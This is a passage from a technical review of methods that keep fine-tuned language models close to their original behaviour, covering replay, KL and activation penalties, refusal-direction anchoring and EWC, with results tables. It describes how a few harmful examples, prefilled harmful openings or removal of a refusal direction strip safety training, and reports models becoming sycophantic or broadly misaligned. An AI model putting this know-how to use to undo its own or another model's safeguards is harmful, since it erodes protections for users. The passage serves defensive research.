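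Newer recipes still use this idea. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes an open model with a trillion parameters, trained by reinforcement learning on many tasks at once. To prevent forgetting, the training objective includes the same kind of term, but computed on hand-picked, high-quality samples.

The amount of old text can be small. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, fine-tuned models of 41 million to 1.3 billion parameters on 12 kinds of text, with pretraining data making up between 0% and 5% of the mix. They measured forgetting as the rise in loss on pretraining text, and fitted it with

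rise in loss = A × D^b / ((1 + B × p) × N)^a + E

Here D is the number of fine-tuning tokens, N the number of parameters, and p the fraction of pretraining data. The other letters are constants fitted separately for each kind of text. Replaying old data therefore has the same effect on forgetting as making the model larger by a factor of 1 + B × p. Bethune and colleagues give 1% as a rule of thumb for preventing forgetting. But by their fitted constants, 1% shrinks the first term about 28-fold for mathematics exercises and 5-fold for GitHub code, but only about 2-fold for English Wikipedia. The models were plain base models, so the experiment provides no evidence about refusals or honesty.

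### How replay differs from a divergence penalty

Replay means training on stored examples with the ordinary prediction loss, so it pulls the policy towards the stored text rather than towards the anchor, as a KL penalty does. Suppose the anchor answers a prompt with A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and the stored example contains A. Replay pushes the policy towards giving A every time, while a KL penalty is zero at 70/30 and grows as the policy moves in either direction. At the first training step, when the policy still equals the anchor, the penalty's gradient is zero, but replay already changes the model.

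The difference mostly disappears if the stored answers are samples from the anchor. The average replay loss is then

KL(anchor || policy) + entropy of the anchor

and the entropy doesn't depend on the policy, so replay has the same average gradient as a forward KL penalty. It is noisier, because each stored answer shows only one token at each position. In exchange, replay doesn't require running the anchor during training.

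Forgetting therefore depends heavily on who wrote the training answers. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) compared SFT with reinforcement learning across several tasks and model families. It found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting, and attributed this mainly to training on the model's own samples and less to the KL penalty. Even samples collected only at the start of each pass through the data reduced forgetting.

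### A few hundred alignment prompts

Developers who want to preserve good behaviour can't write a prompt for every situation, so a small set of prompts has to represent many unseen ones. *Selective Generalization* (Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works with seven methods. Each method used a set of alignment examples that was less than a quarter the size of the training data and did not cover all the situations where the bad behaviour appeared.

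The simplest method mixed the alignment examples into the training data, sometimes with extra weight. Another penalised KL divergence from the original model on those examples, and a third penalised changes in the model's activations on them. Gradient projection removed the part of each task update that lay along the gradient of the alignment loss. DPO trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers alongside the task. Safe LoRA and O-LoRA restricted the directions in which the weights could move.

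For the first task, they trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice, which normally causes emergent misalignment. The goal was a model that gave bad advice on medical questions and behaved well everywhere else. This goal is artificial, but it is a clean test of whether a method can confine what a model learns to one domain. The alignment set held about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers.

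Mixing in these examples made behaviour on general questions slightly worse. Giving them more weight helped, but the model then learned less of the task. The KL penalty and DPO gave the best combinations of general behaviour and task learning, and longer training with the KL penalty improved the results further, but every method still involved a trade-off between the two.

The stored answers may explain part of the gap between mixing and the KL penalty, which is surprising if the two methods are nearly equivalent. The answers did not come from Qwen, and some were only better than the other answer in their pair. Mixing trained the model to imitate these answers, while the KL penalty only compared the fine-tuned model with the original on the same text. Mixing worked better with a more diverse alignment set. Repeating the test with answers sampled from the original model would show how much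 of the gap came from the data.

In the second task, a small Gemma model was trained to find greatest common divisors. In some examples, the user proposed an answer, which was always correct, and asked the model to confirm it. The model got better at mathematics but also became sycophantic, confirming wrong answers that it could have corrected. The alignment set consisted of corrections to false claims about capital cities. Gradient projection did best, and the KL and activation penalties were also promising, but results varied widely across six training runs.

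The corrections about capitals also had limited reach, since only alignment examples about greatest common divisors prevented sycophancy on that topic. Azarbal and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a toy experiment. They trained a model to colour points by a rule, with a trigger word in each prompt. When they then trained it to reverse the colours for words naming positive emotions, its accuracy fell to zero for every other category of word. Replaying examples with a single random string restored much of the accuracy on other random strings. Accuracy was hardest to preserve for words naming negative emotions, which are closest in meaning to the retrained words.

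This suggests choosing prompts that resemble the new task in form but call for the old behaviour. *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* also supports this choice, reporting that misalignment spreads more readily to prompts with a similar functional structure to the fine-tuning prompts. However, a penalty on these prompts is also the most likely to interfere with the new task.

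### The first few tokens of an answer

Developers can also choose which tokens to protect. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) explains that the KL divergence of a whole answer is a sum of per-token divergences, averaged over prefixes that the policy writes. A penalty can therefore weight some positions more than others. In SFT, the prefixes usually come from the dataset instead, and *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* (2026) notes that the sum then no longer exactly equals the whole-answer KL.

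Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared Llama 2 and Gemma chat models with their base models on harmful answers to harmful requests. The KL divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones. Safety training had mostly taught the models to open with a refusal. The base models could already continue one. When the researchers started the Llama base model's answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 69% to 2%.

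Such shallow training is easy to undo. After six gradient steps on a set of 100 harmful examples, Llama's rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 88%, and the first tokens changed most. Qi and colleagues therefore replaced the usual SFT loss at each position t with

−(2/β_t) × ln σ( β_t × ln(policy / anchor) )

where σ is the logistic function, and the policy and anchor probabilities are those of the token in the training example. This multiplies the ordinary SFT gradient by a weight that starts at 1 and shrinks as the policy makes the token more likely than the anchor did. Suppose training has raised a token from 1% to 10%. With β_t = 0.1, the weight is still 0.89, but with β_t = 2 it is 0.02, so learning at that position has almost stopped. They used 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four, and 0.1 for the rest. Unlike a KL penalty, this loss never pulls the policy back. It only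 stops pushing.

With this loss, the 100 harmful examples raised Llama's rate of harmful answers to only 4.6%. After fine-tuning on summarising conversations, a harmless task, the rate was 3.2% instead of 23.4%, and the quality score fell only from 51.7 to 50.1. On grade-school mathematics, Llama's accuracy fell further, from 41.7% to 37.4%, but Gemma's did not fall.

Keeping a fine-tuned model close to the original on the first few tokens of an answer cannot extend the original's safety to later tokens. When an attacker supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the original Llama model gave harmful answers 42% of the time. Qi and colleagues reduced this to 3% by training the model on 256 examples in which the answer starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. The retrained model also stayed safer when they later fine-tuned it on harmless data, but fine-tuning on harmful data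 could still make it unsafe.

### Fifty safety tokens

In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) selected tokens by vocabulary instead of position. Their method, PACT, selects tokens that the aligned model gives more probability than its base model does when answering harmful requests. The top 50 include "cannot" and "assistant", but also "I", "or" and the comma. In a test on Qwen2.5-7B, raising the probability of these tokens cut the rate of successful attacks from 33.5% to 0.5%. Blocking them raised the rate from 33.5% to only 41.5%, so the model can evidently refuse without them.

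PACT adds a forward KL penalty over these 50 tokens to the SFT loss, giving more weight to tokens with a larger gap between the aligned and base models. The main tests mixed 4,500 task examples with 500 harmful ones. The baselines were plain SFT, Qi's constrained loss (called Constrained SFT below) and two methods that restrict weight changes, Safe LoRA and AsFT. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) and news classification (AG News), each followed by the percentage of successful attacks on the HarmBench safety test.

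| Method | GSM8K accuracy | HarmBench attacks | AG News accuracy | HarmBench attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 56.6 | 7.0 | 83.2 | 7.0 |
| Plain SFT | 81.7 | 94.5 | 89.9 | 95.0 |
| Constrained SFT | 56.0 | 80.0 | 89.3 | 45.5 |
| Safe LoRA | 73.7 | 44.5 | 91.1 | 95.0 |
| AsFT | 80.5 | 48.0 | 89.1 | 70.5 |
| PACT | 80.9 | 29.5 | 89.1 | 13.5 |

PACT had the lowest attack rate on both tasks with little loss of accuracy, though its attack rate after GSM8K was still four times that of the original model. Training took 1.6 times as long as plain SFT and used 1.8 times the memory. PACT's lead was narrower against three further baselines on Llama 3.1 8B and AG News. SAFEGRAD, one of the three, had almost the same accuracy and did slightly better on the StrongREJECT safety test, but 9% of HarmBench attacks succeeded, compared with 1% for PACT. Simply adding 500 safe examples to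 the data left the HarmBench attack rate at 84.5%.

Choosing the tokens accounts for little of the improvement. Wang and colleagues started from a KL penalty over the full vocabulary, with which 73% of HarmBench attacks succeeded after AG News training. Restricting the penalty to the 50 tokens lowered this to 69%, and weighting the tokens lowered it to 51.5%. The largest drop, to 10.5%, came from changing the anchor's input. In a harmful training example, the anchor is given an answer that already complies, so its own probability of refusing falls, and keeping the model close to it does little to preserve refusals. PACT therefore mixes in the predictions the anchor makes when given only the answer so far, without the user's request.

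PACT keeps the model close to its anchor, but its weights also push the model towards some safety tokens over others. If the anchor gives two safety tokens equal probability and their weights are 3 and 1, the target probabilities are 75% and 25%. An unchanged copy of the anchor would incur a penalty of at least 0.13 nats, and training would push it towards the more heavily weighted token. This may help explain why the success rate of HarmBench attacks on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 9.5% before fine-tuning to zero after training on GSM8K.

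### Drift on everything else

A penalty applied to only some prompts or tokens does not penalize drift on the rest. Suppose the first five tokens of a 200-token answer match the anchor exactly, and each later token diverges by an average of 0.05 nats. A penalty on only the first five tokens is zero, but the whole answer diverges by 9.75 nats, which is enough for the policy to always show a behaviour that the anchor shows once in 17,000 answers.

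Leaving tokens out of the training loss doesn't keep the model's predictions for them close to the base model either. *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking* (2026) describes a form of SFT that skips tokens where entropy and KL are high. Predictions for the skipped tokens still became less varied and moved away from the base model, because updates for the other tokens change the same weights. The paper's remedy is a KL penalty on only the skipped tokens, which conflicts less with the task loss because that loss doesn't apply to them.

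PACT passed one test aimed at its reliance on refusal words. Wang and colleagues began adversarial training examples with "I'm sorry, I can't help you.", though the later content could still be harmful. With PACT, HarmBench attacks succeeded 5.5% of the time, up from 1.5% without the added sentence, compared with 95% with plain SFT.

The tests of PACT and of Qi's constrained loss cover only the new task and the response to harmful requests, so a model that had become less truthful or more sycophantic could score just as well. Bad medical advice can also begin with the same words as good advice and differ only in the dose, and both methods only weakly constrain the tokens that state the dose.

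## What does a penalty on internal activations preserve?

A language model's residual stream holds one vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. The vector starts as the token's embedding, which depends only on the token itself. Each layer then adds to it twice:

after attention = x + attention(x and the vectors of earlier tokens)

next x = after attention + feed-forward(after attention)

In Llama 3.1 8B, the vector for each token has 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token. A fine-tuned model and its anchor have the same architecture, so training code can give both the same text and compare their vectors number by number. A penalty on the difference constrains the intermediate steps as well as the output.

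### The LDIFS penalty

Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, introduced LDIFS for image recognition. They mostly worked with CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions. At each training step, the code runs the same images through the policy and a frozen copy of the original model. It records the activations at several layers and joins them into one long vector per image, Φ(x). The penalty is the squared distance between the two models' vectors, averaged over the images:

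distance = average of ‖Φ_policy(x) − Φ_anchor(x)‖²

As with a KL penalty, the training loss is the task loss plus β times this distance. Penalizing changes in only the last layer's activations did little to prevent forgetting. The distance is computed on images from the new task, so the method needs no other data.

To measure forgetting, Mukhoti and colleagues froze the fine-tuned image network and trained a linear classifier on its activations for a different task. They compared its accuracy with that of a classifier trained on the original network's activations. The table shows three of their ten fine-tuning tasks. Each cell gives accuracy on the fine-tuning task, then the average change in accuracy on other tasks, in percentage points.

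| Fine-tuning task | No penalty | Weight penalty | LDIFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | 98.9 / −3.8 | 98.2 / −0.9 | 98.2 / +1.3 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 97.5 / −8.7 | 96.5 / −2.1 | 97.0 / −0.3 |
| Car models (Stanford Cars) | 85.0 / −0.6 | 83.9 / +0.5 | 85.3 / −0.2 |

LDIFS had the best average on other tasks in eight of the ten cases. It moved the model's weights further from the original than the weight penalty did, but it kept the activations closer, even for images from datasets that were not in the training data.

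The test allowed a new classifier, so it shows that the activations still contained the information needed for other tasks. Preserving a refusal requires the rest of the model to keep using that information as before, which the test doesn't show. When Kaczér and colleagues applied LDIFS to the residual streams of language models, it had almost no effect on emergent misalignment.

### Squared distance and CKA

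Researchers who compare networks often use centred kernel alignment (CKA) instead of squared distance. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) introduced it for this purpose. The idea is to measure how similar each network's activations are for every pair of inputs, and then compare the two patterns of similarity. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) gives the usual linear version as

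CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖ )

X and Y hold the two networks' activations, with one row per input and each column's average subtracted. ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means the patterns match perfectly.

Rotating all of a network's activations leaves CKA unchanged, and so does multiplying them all by the same number. Adding the same vector to every activation also has no effect, because CKA subtracts the averages. CKA is deliberately sensitive to the rescaling of a single feature. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* explains that a measure unaffected by both rotation and the rescaling of single features would be unaffected by every invertible linear transformation.

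Ignoring rotation makes sense when comparing networks trained separately, because their activation directions need not line up. A fine-tuned model starts as the anchor, so the directions do line up at first, and the squared distance between activations is meaningful. Squared distance detects any change in the activations, including a rotation that later layers have learned to undo.

Neither measure tracks behaviour, as a two-dimensional example shows. Suppose a model's activations have a large coordinate for topic, which is 10 or −10, and a small coordinate for refusal, which is 1 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones. The later layers produce a refusal whenever the refusal coordinate is positive. With one harmful and one harmless request on each topic, the four activations are (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1) and (−10, −1). The table shows what happens if fine-tuning changes these activations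 but not the later layers.

| Change to the activations | Mean squared distance | CKA | Model's refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 3 to every topic coordinate | 9 | 1 | Unchanged |
| Double both coordinates | 101 | 1 | Unchanged |
| Multiply the refusal coordinate by 10 | 81 | 0.71 | Unchanged |
| Rotate by 180 degrees | 404 | 1 | Only harmless requests |
| Add 2 to every refusal coordinate | 4 | 1 | Every request |
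| Lower the refusal coordinate to −1 for harmful requests | 2 | 0.99995 | None |

The last change removes every refusal, yet it has the smallest squared distance in the table and barely affects CKA. Squared distance weights movement equally in every direction, but this model's refusals depend on only one direction. With thousands of dimensions, a change along one direction can be an even smaller part of the total. If the training data contained only harmless requests, the penalty for the last change would be zero.

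### Directions that track a behaviour

An alternative is to find the direction that matters and monitor or protect it. For refusal, the usual method subtracts the average activation over harmless requests from the average over harmful ones. In the example, this gives (0, 2), which points along the refusal coordinate. Adding this direction to a model's activations makes the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes the model more likely to comply with harmful ones.

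Elcock and colleagues used this kind of subtraction to measure how fine-tuning on mathematics and programming changed seven concepts, including refusal, sycophancy and power-seeking. For each concept, they recorded the residual stream at the last token of contrasting examples, such as sycophantic and non-sycophantic replies. They chose the layer that best separated the two groups, and calculated

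separation ratio = distance between group averages after fine-tuning / distance before

A ratio below 1 means the groups have moved closer together. SFT shrank the separation for several concepts, notably refusal and power-seeking, but less so for stereotypes and coordination with other AI systems. RLVR mostly preserved the separations. A KL penalty during SFT partly restored them. For one small Qwen model trained on mathematics, the refusal ratio was 0.87 with a β of 0.05 and 0.92 with stronger penalties.

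Across checkpoints, the change in separation correlated with the change in behaviour for all seven concepts. The absolute correlation was 0.57 for coordination, 0.81 for refusal and 0.95 for power-seeking. The estimates are uncertain, with a 95% interval of 0.19 to 0.82 for coordination, and each training setup had only one run. The correlations were negative for sycophancy and power-seeking, so a developer would need to learn separately for each concept what a shrinking separation means.

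These results make the separation ratio useful for monitoring alignment drift, but they don't test a penalty, because no training run was designed to hold the separation fixed. The correlation also doesn't show whether the smaller separation caused the change in behaviour or merely accompanied it.

The ratio misses some changes too. In the two-dimensional example, it falls to zero when the model stops refusing, but stays at 1 when the model starts refusing everything. It also stays at 1 if the direction rotates without changing length. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) therefore tracks length and angle separately. Neither measurement shows whether the direction still controls refusals, so the paper also removes the direction from each checkpoint's activations and measures how far the refusal rate falls.

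### Penalties on the refusal direction

Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, did test a penalty. They first recalculated the refusal direction during ordinary fine-tuning and found that it turned away from its original angle, fastest in the first pass through the data. Their method, ProCon, uses the original direction r, scaled to length 1. At each layer and each token of a training answer, it adds

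| r · x_policy − r · x_anchor |

to the penalty. The dot product measures how far an activation extends along r, so movement at right angles to r is free. In the two-dimensional example, shifting the topic coordinate by 3 would incur no penalty, while removing the refusals would incur a penalty of 2 on each harmful request.

They fine-tuned three chat models on a mix of reasoning problems and general dialogue. A light penalty throughout training helped, but a strong one reduced what the models learned. They then tried a strong penalty for the first few passes through the data, followed by SFT without the penalty. They also tried adding 1,000 safety examples. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, averaged over six tests.

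| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 6.1 | 5.7 | 18.9 |
| Plain SFT | 61.2 | 71.3 | 69.1 |
| Light penalty throughout | 28.8 | 62.7 | 36.3 |
| Strong penalty at the start | 20.5 | 37.9 | 33.5 |
| Strong penalty at the start, plus safety examples | 12.9 | 9.2 | 17.6 |

In all of these runs, accuracy on the reasoning task stayed within one percentage point of plain SFT. The main drawback was longer training. The strong early penalty added about four passes through the data for the Llama models and sixteen for Qwen2, on top of the usual ten. Including safety examples halved the number of extra passes.

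Du and colleagues added safety examples because ordinary training requests all lie on the harmless side of the refusal direction. The examples may also have helped by teaching the model to refuse, since without any penalty they cut the success rate of attacks on Llama 2 to 35.3%. The penalty still contributed a good deal, because combining it with the examples worked better than using either alone. The early penalty was less effective when the training data also included 100 harmful examples. Attacks on Llama 2 then succeeded 39.8% of the time with the penalty alone and 15.2% of the time with safety examples added.

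ProCon keeps its direction fixed throughout training. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025), which uses the refusal direction in a different safety method, reports that recalculating the direction as the model changed made it very unstable.

Preserving a single direction may also not be enough. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that refusal involves more than one. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) trained models in which several directions could each trigger refusals. In its version of Llama 3 8B, adding any one of three directions cut compliance with harmless requests to below 10%. A penalty that kept only one of them fixed would still let the others change.

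Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, protect several directions at once. Their method leaves the model's weights frozen and learns small edits to its activations at chosen layers. It splits each edit into a part within the space spanned by the refusal directions and a part at right angles to that space, and penalises only the squared length of the first part. With different penalty strengths, Llama 3.1 8B gave these results:

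| β | Successful attacks (%) | Task score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41 | 78.1 |
| 0.01 | 27 | 77.9 |
| 0.05 | 17 | 77.6 |
| 0.1 | 12 | 77.2 |
| 0.2 | 9 | 76.4 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 74.9 |

The attack rate before training was 7%, so the strongest penalty prevented any increase, but it lowered the task score by 3.2 points. A weaker penalty gave most of the benefit with a much smaller drop in the task score.

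Asif and Amiri also compared RefusalGuard with ordinary LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small addition to the weights. After Llama 3.1 8B was trained on medical questions, attacks from the AdvBench test succeeded 4% of the time with RefusalGuard and 35% with LoRA. Accuracy on the medical questions was 77.5% with RefusalGuard and 79.2% with LoRA. After training on ten harmful examples, attacks succeeded 0.85% of the time with RefusalGuard and 70.5% with LoRA, but RefusalGuard scored 6.5 to 9 points lower on three tests of general ability. The two methods differ in both the penalty and the way the model learns, so the results for different values of β are better evidence about the penalty itself.

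### Blocking features linked to misalignment

Refusal is convenient to study because harmful and harmless requests are easy to collect. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to search for the directions relevant to emergent misalignment. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks an activation down into a few features from a list of tens of thousands, each with its own direction.

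They first trained Llama 3.1 8B to give bad financial advice until it became broadly misaligned, then looked for the features whose average activation had changed most. They kept a feature only if pushing the original model along its direction caused misalignment and pushing the misaligned model the opposite way reduced it. From these, they chose the 20 with the strongest effects that didn't make the answers incoherent.

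A new fine-tuning run then starts from the original model with a penalty on those 20 features at layer 20. For a feature that rises with misalignment, the penalty at each token is

max(0, policy's activation − anchor's activation)²

For a feature whose activation falls as misalignment rises, the two terms swap places. The penalty is one-sided, so it doesn't apply when a feature moves away from misalignment. ProCon penalises movement in either direction.

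After plain SFT on bad financial advice, the model gave misaligned answers to 40% of unrelated questions, while the original model gave none. The strongest penalty cut this to 2.8% but made 12% of answers incoherent. A weaker penalty, with a β of 13,000, gave a better trade-off. Averaged over six kinds of training data, including insecure code and bad legal advice, it reduced misalignment by 93%. Incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the training task fell by 4.1% of its original level. Some conflict between the penalty and the training task was likely, because the task was to give bad answers within one field. The features from the financial model worked for all six kinds of data.

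Penalising random features didn't reduce misalignment, and choosing features only by how much they had changed worked less well than also testing their effects. Across the penalty strengths that Ustaomeroglu and Qu tried, BLOCK-EM removed more misalignment than a KL penalty for a similar loss of task performance.

Misalignment gradually returned when training continued for more passes through the data, even with strong penalties. Freezing the layers after the penalty didn't prevent this, so changes in those layers weren't necessary for misalignment to return. Replacing the layer-20 activations with the original model's while the fine-tuned model generated its answers removed the misalignment, so the cause was already present at that layer. A new search at layer 20 found other features that could also produce misaligned behaviour. Adding them to the penalty kept misalignment lower during long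 training.

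## What does keeping the weights close preserve?

A plain penalty on weight changes can be computed without choosing prompts or running the anchor during training. But distance between weights can be a poor guide to behaviour, as the network with swapped hidden units showed. The simplest methods don't account for this, while others use an estimate of how much each change matters.

### Squared distance from the starting weights

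Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, proposed a penalty called L2-SP, where SP stands for "starting point":

(β/2) × ‖θ − θ₀‖²

Here θ lists all the policy's weights and θ₀ lists the anchor's. Fine-tuning at the time usually included weight decay, which replaces θ₀ with zero and so pulls the model away from what it learned in pretraining. Li and colleagues compared the two penalties on image classifiers. Each cell below gives accuracy on the new task, then the change in accuracy on the original task, in percentage points. The last column adds a weighting that the next two parts explain.

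| New task | Weight decay | L2-SP | L2-SP with Fisher weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor scenes | 79.6 / −24.1 | 84.2 / −5.3 | 84.0 / −4.9 |
| Dog breeds | 81.4 / −14.1 | 85.1 / −4.7 | 85.1 / −4.2 |
| Everyday objects | 85.3 / −16.9 | 86.4 / −3.6 | 86.0 / −3.2 |

L2-SP prevented most of the forgetting and also improved performance on the new tasks, which had little training data. This improvement depends on the old knowledge being useful for the new task. *Non-binary deep transfer learning for image classification* (2021) found that L2-SP did worse than weight decay on datasets less like the original one.

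Li and colleagues also calculated how far a model moves under the penalty, assuming that the task loss is shaped like a bowl. In a direction where the bowl has curvature c, the model moves a fraction c / (c + β) of the way from the anchor to the best weights for the new task. With β = 1, it moves 90% of the way where the curvature is 9, and 9% of the way where it is 0.1.

The curvature in this formula is that of the new task's loss, so the formula doesn't account for damage to old behaviour. L2-SP allows a large change in refusals if changing the weights that produce them greatly reduces the new task's loss. It also limits weight changes that would have been harmless.

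### From weight changes to output changes

A better penalty needs an estimate of how much each weight change alters the outputs. Write δ for the change in the weights, θ − θ₀. For a given prompt, forward KL is the average of

ln anchor(y) − ln policy(y)

over the anchor's answers. For small δ, we can expand ln policy(y) in powers of δ. The first-order term averages to zero, because the probabilities must still sum to one. The second-order term leaves

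KL ≈ ½ × δᵀFδ

F is the Fisher matrix, the average of g × gᵀ over the anchor's answers, where g is the gradient of an answer's log probability with respect to the weights. Reverse KL has the same approximation because it differs from forward KL only in higher-order terms. According to Zhang and Ba, the error grows with the cube of the step's length.

The eigenvectors of F are directions in weight space, and their eigenvalues measure how sharply the outputs change along them. Take a step of length 0.1 along each of two directions:

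eigenvalue 100: ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5 nats

eigenvalue 0.01: ½ × 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.00005 nats

L2-SP penalizes both steps equally, though the first changes the outputs 10,000 times as much as the second. The first step changes them by half a nat, which is more than enough to make a one-in-a-thousand behaviour a hundred times more common. The model would have to move a distance of 10 along the second direction to change the outputs by the same amount.

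Language models seem to have a few sensitive directions and many insensitive ones. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) estimated the Fisher matrix for individual weight matrices from 100 safe answers in a safety dataset. A few eigenvalues were large and the rest dropped off sharply. Which directions are sensitive depends on the text used for the estimate. A direction that matters for refusals may not matter for arithmetic, so a Fisher-weighted penalty still depends on the choice of prompts.

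### Elastic weight consolidation

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) turns this approximation into a penalty. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, add to the loss for the new task

(β/2) × Σ Fᵢ × (θᵢ − θ₀ᵢ)²

where Fᵢ is the diagonal entry of the Fisher matrix for weight i, computed on the old task. They compare the penalty to a set of springs that hold each weight near its old value, with stiffer springs for more important weights. Old data is necessary only for computing F once, before the new training starts.

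"Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks" first tested elastic weight consolidation (EWC) on a series of digit-recognition tasks, each of which scrambled the pixels differently. Without a penalty for changing the weights, the network forgot the first task as it learned the second. With an equally strong penalty on every weight, it remembered more of the first task but couldn't learn the second properly. EWC, which penalizes changes more heavily for weights that matter more to earlier tasks, allowed it to do both. The paper then tested agents trained on ten Atari games in turn, counting human-level play on one game as 1 point. Without EWC, the total score stayed below 1. With it, the agents learned several games, though they scored less than ten separately trained networks.

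Fisher weighting can offer only a small improvement over a plain distance. In Li and colleagues' image tests, it reduced forgetting by about half a percentage point compared with L2-SP.

One reason may be that EWC keeps only the diagonal of F. The full matrix for a model with 8 billion weights would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, so some simplification is unavoidable, but the diagonal leaves out interactions between weights. Suppose two weights push an output in opposite directions, and their Fisher matrix has 50 in both diagonal entries and −50 in the other two. The table compares the KL approximations from the full matrix and from its diagonal, in nats.

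| Change | Full Fisher matrix | Diagonal only |
|---|---|---|
| Raise both weights by 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Raise one by 0.1 and lower the other by 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The diagonal version of the Fisher matrix penalises a harmless change and puts too small a penalty on a damaging one. For image generators, *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) proposes keeping a single direction of the full matrix instead.

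Published code also computes the diagonal in different ways. Van de Ven (2025) compared them in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*. The exact method averages the squared gradient over every possible output, weighted by the model's probabilities. Several popular libraries instead add up the gradients for a batch of examples and square the sum, so opposing gradients cancel. On a series of image tasks, accuracy was 84.9% with the exact method, 83.4% with the batched one and 69.5% without EWC. On an easier series both methods did equally well, but the batched one needed a penalty strength orders of magnitude larger. A penalty strength β taken from one paper may therefore not work with another paper's code.

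The exact method gave 84.6% with only 500 examples, so van de Ven recommends using fewer examples to save computation. For a language model, however, the exact method requires a separate gradient for each token in the vocabulary at every position, so sampling tokens from the model is more practical.

EWC is still used. *Act on What You See* (2026) first trains a robot-navigation model to behave considerately around people, then trains it to brake before collisions. An EWC penalty in the second stage protects the behaviour learned in the first. The penalty uses Fisher values computed only on frames without danger, where the robot should carry on as before.

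### Where the approximation breaks

The Fisher matrix describes the model at the anchor, so it can be very inaccurate for larger changes to the weights. For example, if a model has two possible answers, A and B, and its only weight is the log-odds of A, that weight's Fisher value is p × (1 − p), where p is the anchor's probability of A.

| Anchor's probability of A | Policy's probability of A | ½ × δᵀFδ | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
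|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.021 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 0.5 | 0.999 | 5.96 | 0.69 | 2.76 |
| 0.999 | 0.5 | 0.024 | 2.76 | 0.69 |

The approximation is good for the small change but far too high for the second. The last row matters more for safety. If A is a refusal, the anchor refuses almost every time, and small weight changes hardly affect that. The Fisher value, which EWC uses to measure importance, can therefore be low for a thoroughly trained refusal. Here it is only 0.001, so EWC puts almost no penalty on a change that halves the refusal rate.

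Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw signs of such overconfidence when they added random noise to the weights of an agent that played the Atari game Breakout. The agent tolerated noise better when the noise was smaller in weights with high Fisher values, so those values do carry information. But noise only in directions that were irrelevant according to the Fisher matrix did as much harm as this scaled noise, when it should have done none.

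Springer and colleagues describe another case where the approximation can be misleading. In a space with billions of dimensions, a random update would almost entirely miss a few sensitive directions. Even if the first gradient of a new task also misses them, the gradient changes as the weights move, and this can bend the path towards them. The bend moves the weights by an amount that grows with the square of training time. KL depends on the square of that displacement, so the damage grows at least with the fourth power of training time, and doubling the training time multiplies it by at least 16.

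This result holds only early in training, and only if the path bends towards the sensitive directions. The experiments tested whether sensitivity is concentrated and whether movement along sensitive directions goes with harmful answers, but they did not test the rate of growth. The argument is a good reason to distrust a defence that removes the sensitive part of the update once, at the start. It is weaker against EWC, which penalises the total displacement from the anchor whatever path the model took.

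Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, tested whether EWC preserves refusals. They gave the Llama 2 7B base model safety training and then fine-tuned it on harmless data. They also tried penalising changes in the final layer's activations on the new data, and a replay method that trains the model to match the safety-trained model's stored outputs on old safety prompts. The table gives the percentage of successful attacks, then the score on the new task.

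| Method | Mathematics (GSM8K) | Python code |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SFT | 66.0 / 24.8 | 46.4 / 20.7 |
| EWC | 44.8 / 23.8 | 8.7 / 8.5 |
| Final-layer activation penalty | 2.7 / 20.4 | 4.3 / 18.9 |
| Replay with stored outputs | 0.5 / 22.0 | 0.5 / 18.9 |

EWC preserved little safety on mathematics and blocked more than half of the learning on code. Tuning β separately for each task might have worked better. The activation penalty was much more effective here, but it failed when 20% of the mathematics data was harmful, with attacks succeeding 55.6% of the time.

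### Limits on the form of the update

Instead of penalising weight changes, developers can restrict which changes are possible. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

W = W₀ + A × B

For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a LoRA update of rank 8 has 65,536 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. The rank limits how many independent directions the update has, but not which directions they are or how large the update is.

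Even a rank of 1 is enough to remove a behaviour that depends on one direction in the activations. If u is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1, then

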